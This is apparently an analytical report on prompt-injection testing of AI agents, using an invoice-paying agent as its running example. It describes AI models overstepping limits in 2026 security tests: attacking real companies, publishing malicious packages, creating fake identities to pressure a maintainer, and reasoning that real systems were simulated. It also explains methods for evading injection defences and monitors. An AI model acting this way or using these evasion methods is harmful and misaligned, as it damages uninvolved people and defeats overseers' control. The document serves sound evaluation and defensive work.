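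Another possible basis is a history of finding and fixing flaws. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from about 290 to 1,050 as engineers removed faults, while the total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 in the same units. Testing increased nearly twelvefold but reliability improved less than fourfold, because the common faults show up first. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A developer that retrains a model on every successful attack will probably see the same diminishing returns, and each retrained model needs new tests.

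Knowledge of a system's design can add much more. If ordinary code in the finance system rejects any payment to an account not on file, engineers can read the code and explain why no wording in an email will get around it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real system, and that proofs can contain mistakes. They expect good design, a good record and a clean test together to justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

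This gap is a problem in safety standards too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, although another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. They cite guidance for British nuclear plants, which told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more protection have to get it from separate systems. This supports limiting the invoice agent whatever the tests show, at least where one failure would be disastrous, but not for payments of £5,000, where 0.2% is good enough and 1,500 independent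 trials are feasible. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. They think how much a company can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A test can give more information if it records how close each attack came to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use a test of a few hundred queries to forecast a model's failures across tens of thousands. They start from the idea that a query that fails once may still have a small chance of working if someone sends it again, which they call its elicitation probability.

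For the invoice agent, the method would go as follows.

1. Testers collect 1,000 malicious PDFs and run each one many times, so that each has an estimated probability of success, however small.
2. They convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the small values.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rarity (the best PDF is one in 1,000, the second-best two in 1,000, and so on).
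4. They extend the line to estimate how well the best PDF in 10,000 or 100,000 would work.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Suppose the best PDF in 100 works 0.1% of the time, or 10^−3, and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time, or 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again each time the number of PDFs grows tenfold. The best PDF in 10,000 would then work about 4.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13%, although the testers never saw a rate above 1%.

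Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological instructions, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

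Forecasts like these would help a developer decide where to look next, but an error of a factor of ten matters a lot to the manufacturer. If criminals found the best PDF and sent it 100 times a year, with £5,000 at stake each time, a forecast success rate of 1% would mean a yearly loss of £5,000, but the true figure could be £500 or £50,000. Approvals cost £16,000, so the manufacturer couldn't tell from the forecast whether to keep them.

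The method also needs some attacks to succeed. In the browser test with auto mode, all ten attempts failed in each of the 129 scenarios, so there is no line to fit. Testers would have to repeat each attack hundreds of times, or measure partial success, such as how often the model tries to comply before the classifier stops it. With only ten points, the line can also vary a lot between samples.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, that their attackers didn't adapt, and that they never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample. They think the line would still fit beyond that range, but haven't checked.

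### The condition behind every figure

All of these calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The formula 3/*n* gives an upper limit on the success rate for the pool of attacks the testers drew from. A larger *n* makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't make the pool more like the attacks criminals will use. In the commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate for that pool could be as high as 0.42% if the attempts were independent. Johann Rehberger's later success doesn't contradict that figure, because he designed his attack for the purpose and it was never part of the pool.

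Developers and their customers have or could collect most of the data that could settle a good part of the argument about bounded autonomy. Developers could publish the number of successes in each scenario, how many people wrote the attacks, and how the success rate changed with more attempts. Anthropic's two counts per test are enough to reveal clustering but not to measure it well. The single score that VentureBeat found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can't reveal clustering.

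Customers could report how many hostile messages reach their agents and what share succeed. At 100 messages a year, one manufacturer would need 15 years to collect the 1,500 needed to check a success rate of 0.2%. Fifteen similar companies could do it in one year if they pooled their records and reliably noticed every success. Checking a rate of one in a million would take 30,000 company-years of records.

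The most useful comparison would be between a developer's published forecast of how often attacks will succeed in real use and what customers later report. If such forecasts proved accurate for several models, attack success rates would deserve much of the weight that supporters of bounded autonomy give them. More clean test results would be a poor reason to give an agent more authority if most real losses came from attacks unlike anything in the tests.

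## Whether test attackers and test tasks resemble real ones

Criminals who target invoice agents can read about common defences, buy access to the same models and rewrite an email that fails. A fixed set of stored attacks can't adjust, so a defence may do very well against it but fail badly against an attacker who adapts.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed CAISI, published results from attacking an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The institute's red-teamers then developed new attacks for that agent, and the best succeeded in 81%.

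### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. The table gives six of the results, each as the share of test cases in which the attackers eventually succeeded.

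| Defence | How it works | Test cases broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
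| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Against adaptive attackers, the other six defences did no better than the ones in the table.

Most of the attacks came from programs that work in a loop. Against the invoice agent, such a program would write several versions of the hidden sentence, run a copy of the agent on each, and score how close each came to changing Norbury's account number. It would then rewrite the best versions and try again. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

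The successful attacks often looked like office routine. In one, the attackers got past a detector by claiming that a new company policy required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain temporary file. Another got past MELON, which repeats each run with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. The attackers added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore their instructions, so the agent misbehaved only in the real run.

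These results are a good reason to disregard success rates from stored attacks. They are weaker evidence of how much work a real criminal would need to do, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and gave the search program the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider who emails the invoice agent can't see. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited measure that stops unsophisticated attacks.

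*SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training a model to resist injections, which cut adaptive attackers' success rates by about a factor of ten. The attacks that still worked took 227 queries on average, up from 109 for the undefended model, and their average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That cost wouldn't deter anyone who hopes to steal £5,000, but needing 227 queries might, because an attacker who can't practise unnoticed on the real agent would have to build an imitation and guess at its instructions and tools.

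Many of the attacks that still worked after this training presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one set of 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's real task 75 times. An attacker could similarly write in an invoice that the finance system requires the agent to "confirm" a new account number before paying. The agent would then pay the invoice and report success.

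Claims about adaptive testing also need checking, because researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who know how the defence works from attackers who refine their attempts by querying the target repeatedly. A tester may do one without the other. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, the attacker had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Even so, Anthropic's figures are much harder to dismiss than the 1% for Spotlighting, because capable attackers were trying to raise them. A better attacker might raise them further.

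### What happened in the Arena

The Gray Swan competition gives the broadest picture of what human attackers can do. Across its 41 scenarios, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST, which includes CAISI, values such competitions for showing how AI systems hold up under attack.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, and Gray Swan concludes that "more effort from attackers always produced more breaks". But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted as another success. The steady rise shows that participants kept finding wordings that worked, though they may have run out of new ideas much earlier. For some models, successes began to rise faster when somebody found a template that others could reuse.

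Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and tried them on the other models. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The sample of 44 is small, and participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these figures. Still, a manufacturer that runs its invoice agent on a cheaper model should expect attacks developed against the best models to work on it.

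Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, where the attacker gets one chance to insert text and the agent responds once. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and knew which tool call they had to cause and which tools the agent had already used. A stranger writing to the invoice agent would know much less. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models.

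They nevertheless warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real deployments. Participants put uneven effort into different models and scenarios, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

The upper bound accounts for what attackers know but not for how skilled they are, because an average rate includes beginners' first attempts as well as experts' best ones. A criminal as good as the top participants could succeed more than 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. The bound also doesn't cover attacks spread over several messages. For example, a fraudster using Norbury's hijacked mailbox could mention a coming change of bank on Monday, thank the manufacturer for noting it on Wednesday, and send the invoice on Friday.

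Attacks didn't necessarily succeed more often in more realistic scenarios. They succeeded 4.82% of the time when agents used business tools, 3.13% when agents operated a screen and 2.51% when agents wrote code. Gray Swan had built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while a language model simulated some of the tool results in the business scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real transcripts looked more like the models' safety training. If they are right, a test with artificial data could make an agent look more vulnerable than it is.

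### How tests wear out

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and they succeeded against every model in every type of scenario. The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Most of the 19 models tested on it failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

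The benchmark didn't stay difficult for long. Anthropic was still using ART in May 2026, according to a comparison by VentureBeat, but by July had retired it as saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), also from July, says the company's latest models have saturated the robustness tests in common use. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find harder cases.

A saturated benchmark can mean that models have become more robust in general, or only that they resist the kinds of attack in the benchmark. ART's organisers planned to keep its leaderboard private and add new attacks regularly, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. At least some of the improvement in Anthropic's models seems to be general, because adaptive attackers also succeed against them less often than they used to. A buyer who sees only another developer's high ART score can't tell which explanation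 applies.

Gray Swan has responded by continuing to hold competitions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the latest, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios every week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has its safeguards on. The models tested are therefore much closer to what the manufacturer would buy than those in the earlier contest, which had their filters off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the contest among outside parties' tests of Reflection's model, but overall results for the sponsors' models don't appear to be public yet.

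A low success rate in future results will be harder to interpret than it was in 2025. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for it. If people like that lose interest, success rates could fall even if the models don't improve. Gray Swan could help by publishing how many participants had beaten a frontier model before and how long participants spent on each scenario.

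### Thousands of attacks, a handful of techniques

Red-team reports often cite the number of successful attacks as a sign of thoroughness. He et al. tested whether a larger number is more useful to the defender. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% with 4,282.

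Developers commonly use test attacks to train a model to resist injections. In one study, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on PISmith's collection of attacks and another on RL-Hammer's smaller collection. They then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The most successful kind hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%.

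The likely explanation is repetition. An attack program earns a reward whenever it succeeds, so once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, training does little to push it toward others. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it met their variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

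He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and with a training method that copies correct actions. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
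| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 8 | 6 |

PISmith's collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that more attacks needn't improve a defence, but only weak evidence that they make it worse.

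The evidence for the repetition itself is better. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic techniques. They scored how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, while a new program that earned extra reward for unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.6. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found similar narrowing in another trained attacker. Attacks framed as hypothetical questions rose from 14.4% of its successes early in training to 63.2% later.

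Suppose the manufacturer's testers make 1,000 attempts to redirect a payment and 200 succeed (these figures are invented). Of the successful attempts, 180 use a PDF with a claim that a manager has already approved the new account, and the other 20 use a PDF that imitates a message from the finance system. Engineers then train the agent to ignore claims of prior approval. When the testers rerun all 1,000 attempts, the success rate falls from 20% to 2%.

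If the testers tried the imitation message only 40 times, it works half the time both before and after the fix. A criminal who starts with that technique would then be as likely to succeed as before, despite the apparent tenfold improvement. The report should therefore list two findings and give the number of attempts and successes for each.

*AutoPI* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. It sorts attacks by technique and calculates coverage, the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once. It also measures how much successful attacks differ, using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the techniques used by two attacks that appear in only one of them. If one PDF claims prior approval and imitates a system message, and another claims prior approval and threatens a late fee, two of the three techniques appear in only one PDF, so the distance is 2/3. An average near 0 means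 the testers mostly found attacks that use the same techniques.

A test can score high on coverage and still miss the technique that matters, because the score counts only techniques on a list. What goes on the list depends on who writes it. A security researcher might not think to include an ordinary-looking notice of a new bank account, which an accounts clerk would recognise as a common fraud.

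### Why FrontierBreach gives a higher number

PromptArmor reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 and the newer Fable 5.2 each succeeded in 10.0% of the test cases in its FrontierBreach benchmark, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for each model. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are mostly far lower, but the companies tested different things.

| | Anthropic's browser test | Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | FrontierBreach |
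| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Work on web pages | Competition scenarios | Long office tasks |
| Attacks | Written by professional red-teamers | Stored attacks from competitions | Generated from real attack methods |
| Attempts | 10 per scenario | Up to 15 | Listed as *k* = 5 |
| Safeguards | Tested with and without | Off | Presumably off |
| Result for Opus 5 | 0% with safeguards, 3.70% of attempts without | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | 10.0% of cases |

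PromptArmor used a program to add attacks to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, based on methods its researchers had seen in real incidents. The attacker might aim to steal data or plant ransomware. An agent on a long task reads many files and often has good reason to follow instructions in them, which probably makes a planted instruction harder to recognise. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, while Anthropic's browser figures come from tests with extended thinking.

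The number of attempts could explain much of the difference. If PromptArmor counts a case as a failure when any of five attempts works, 10.0% of cases corresponds to about 2% of attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. If it averages over the five, the rate per attempt is 10.0%. Every percentage on its leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, which would fit either 210 cases or 42 cases with five attempts each. With 42 cases, the true margin of error would be wider than 4.2 points, because attempts at the same case tend to have similar results.

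Anthropic's own result is close to PromptArmor's when counted by scenario. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 5 within ten attempts in 11 of 129 browser scenarios, or 8.5%. So the two companies may not disagree much about the model, but they disagree more about what a customer should expect. PromptArmor's leaderboard ranks models, while Anthropic's 0% is for a model with auto mode on, and nobody has published a FrontierBreach result with auto mode on.

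PromptArmor works in AI security and vendor risk, so alarming results are good for its business. It also advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on frontier models, which gives it a reason to favour attacks that work. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, report even higher rates from a benchmark of 215 scenarios across 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time against eight models without a guard. As a model developer, Anthropic has the opposite incentive. These incentives don't make the measurements wrong, but a buyer should expect a security company to look for hard cases and a developer to emphasise the configuration that does best.

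The tests agree more on how models rank than on how often attacks succeed. On FrontierBreach, the attack success rate is 10.0% for Opus 5 and 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, the rates within 15 attempts are 2.0% and 20.0%. The manufacturer could reasonably use either test to choose between those two models. It couldn't use either to calculate its expected loss, because the tests give different rates for Opus 5, and removing the clerk from small payments would be justified at 2% but not at 10%.

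### Matched tests and real attacks

A neutral tester could resolve much of this disagreement with little effort by running Opus 5 on FrontierBreach's tasks four times, with stored attacks and then adaptive attackers, each with auto mode off and on, and reporting every result per attempt and per case. If auto mode cut the success rate of stored attacks to near zero, the safeguards would explain most of the gap with Anthropic's headline figure. If the rate stayed near 10%, long office tasks would pose a problem that the browser test missed, and the manufacturer should worry about its own agent, which also reads other people's documents.

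In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the same models with attacks in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a developer that uses only one can look better or worse than its competitors because of which one it chose.

Matched tests would explain why the benchmarks differ, but only data on real attacks can show which benchmark is closest to what criminals do. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. Investigators could sort the attacks they find by technique and check how many techniques had already appeared in red-team tests. If nearly all had, test results would deserve much more trust. If criminals mostly relied on plausible requests from hijacked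 supplier accounts, the manufacturer could learn little about its own risk from success rates for simulated control panels and fake system messages.

Without waiting for investigators, the manufacturer could set up a decoy invoice inbox, connect it to a copy of the agent with fake suppliers and no real money, and save every message that tries to give the agent instructions. Those messages would make better test material than anything the testers invent. However, the decoy would mainly catch attacks sent to thousands of companies at once. It would miss an attack from a former clerk who knows the names of the agent's tools, because the clerk would write to the real inbox.

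## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to production

A decoy inbox would attract real attacks, but they would reach a copy of the manufacturer's agent with fake suppliers and no real money. The live agent has more connections, a longer history and perhaps other agents working alongside it. The copy may also act differently from the live agent if something about its setup looks like a test. Either difference could stop a good result from carrying over to production, and the two need different remedies.

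### Failures between the parts

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in 2025, came from ordinary parts of the product working together.

1. An outsider sent an employee an email that read like normal business text, so the filter for planted instructions let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search fetched the email along with internal documents because it seemed relevant.
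3. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential information into its answer, in a form that pointed to an outside address.
4. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, by way of a Microsoft service that the product trusted, and the information left with the request.

Employees want Copilot to search old email, and most web software loads linked content. Testers who only typed hostile prompts into the model would probably have missed the flaw, as would a web-security team that only checked the list of trusted addresses. A useful test has to follow the whole route, with a tester planting an email as an outsider, asking an ordinary question as an employee and watching what leaves the network. An agent with ten connected systems has many such routes to test, since those systems form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four.

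Memory can carry a mistake from one task into the next. Suppose the invoice agent reads an email on Monday in which someone posing as Norbury Packaging mentions a new bank account. The agent takes no action on the email but saves a note that says "Norbury has moved to a new account". On Friday the harness loads the note as part of the agent's own memory, with nothing to show that the claim came from a stranger. A test that starts each run with an empty memory would never produce this failure.

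Something similar happened in a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. On long tasks, a harness often replaces the agent's history with a summary to save space. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The agent then kept working from that summary.

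An agent also needs a working way to abandon a task. In January 2026, during another security test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack. Anthropic reports that the model recognised the problem and tried to end the task, but an error in the harness made the command fail. The model tried to do so seven more times, and it also explored the surrounding network and broke into a machine belonging to an outside organisation. If testers had looked only at the model's first response, they would have recorded a sensible decision to stop. The manufacturer should check what its agent does when it tries to pass an invoice to a clerk and gets an error message.

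Models can become less likely to follow an instruction as a task goes on. Anthropic replayed parts of several security tests in which models had acted outside the permitted scope, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. The model was already heading towards a harmful action in these replays, so the figures don't apply directly to an agent doing routine work. But they are a good reason to test a rule such as "never change bank details" late in a long session as well as at the start.

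Agents can also affect each other without anyone connecting them. The testers in the July test had set up separate runs, but according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The manufacturer's invoice agent could similarly influence a purchasing agent if both can write in the notes field of a supplier's record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has a section on unintended communication between agents.

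### When a different model answers

The model a company chooses may not handle every request. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has classifiers that detect dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers, the request can go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic first included these hand-overs in its prompt-injection tests with this release.

Gray Swan ran its benchmark 7,124 times against Fable 5.1, and 23% of runs fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that fell back (0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 that stayed on Fable 5.1 (0.07%). Anthropic concludes that falling back doesn't make the system less robust on this benchmark.

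That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. With one success in 1,653 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.29% even if the runs were independent. The two groups also contain different kinds of work. Most fallbacks happened in coding, where attacks on Fable 5.1 rarely worked, while most successful attacks happened in computer use, where fallbacks were uncommon. Running the same coding scenarios on both models would be a fairer comparison. Opus 4.8 also did far worse than Opus 5 in the browser test described earlier.

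Invoices rarely mention computer viruses or pathogens, so the manufacturer's agent would probably fall back to another model less often than a coding agent would. But an invoice from a supplier of laboratory chemicals might accidentally trigger the biology classifier, and an attacker might try to trigger it deliberately. The manufacturer should record which model handled each request and include some fallback cases in its tests.

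### How quickly a result expires

The test results a buyer relies on can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's July system card, attackers given 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started running the test with its standard classifiers and fallbacks on, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

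Small changes to the prompt or the systems an agent encounters can substantially change its behaviour. Anthropic replayed a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after mistaking it for a fictional target. Under the original conditions, the model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. This fell to about 23% when Anthropic added a notice to one of those systems saying that access wasn't permitted, and to zero with a stronger note in the user's message. If an agent was tested with such a note and someone later removed it to shorten the prompt, the test result would no longer apply.

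Changing an agent's tools can create a new way to reach existing data. If the manufacturer lets its agent open links in supplier emails, it needs to retest whether information can leave the company, even though the model and the prompt have not changed.

Changes to the model itself are the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It had retested the model after the change, but the tests didn't show how much the change would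 matter.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for. Both methods depend on the model's own account, which may be incomplete.

A model may behave better than usual if it detects signs that someone is checking its behaviour, and the test will then make it look too safe. Signs that the people and systems around it are simulated may instead lead it to take more risks, because nobody can get hurt, and the test will then make it look too dangerous.

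Järviniemi and colleagues measured both suspicions in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model received a target it was allowed to attack and a summary saying that earlier attempts had failed. The researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody unconnected with the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains free software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
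| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

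Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the two models with zeros at the bottom, gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5's reasons would mostly still apply if the attack were easier, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reported that it couldn't find a way to do it. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often without being any less cautious.

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in attacks from 60% to nearly zero comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

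By contrast, GPT-6 Astra might attack less often on real systems than it did in the test, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. But Astra's instructions prohibited attacking those targets in the simulation too, so its 32% attack rate still counts against it.

Models sometimes also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of a model's internal deployment traffic. That is low compared with the rates in tests, although OpenAI measured a different model on different tasks. At the same rate, an agent handling the manufacturer's 27,000 invoices a year would show such signs on about 205 of them.

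Nobody has cleanly measured how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts and found that models which recognised an alignment test generally didn't attack. In Anthropic's own simulated challenges, however, suspicion accompanied harmful behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all those harmful runs, the model had described at least some of its surroundings as fake. This is strong evidence of a link, but a model might call its surroundings fake because it has already decided to attack.

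The manufacturer could easily reveal that the agent is being tested. A supplier called Test Company Ltd, invoices for round amounts and an inbox with no history would all be clues. An agent that noticed them might check each payment more carefully than usual, or it might release a doubtful one because no real money was at stake.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, several developers and testers began to discover that models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data.

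In the first case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the three incidents mentioned earlier, and the company disclosed a fourth in September.

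| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
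| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated, then real, at which point it stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

In all four incidents, Anthropic, unaware of the configuration error, had told the model that it had no internet access. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

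The AISI incident differed in that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what they could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organisations.

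In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and at Google, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

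### Evidence the models discounted

Anthropic first blamed the incidents mostly on the test set-up. It called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that let it continue.

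Its best evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the task. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the system as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task.

Anthropic then edited the record to make the surroundings look more real and let the model continue. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. It stopped using its original route only when told plainly that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

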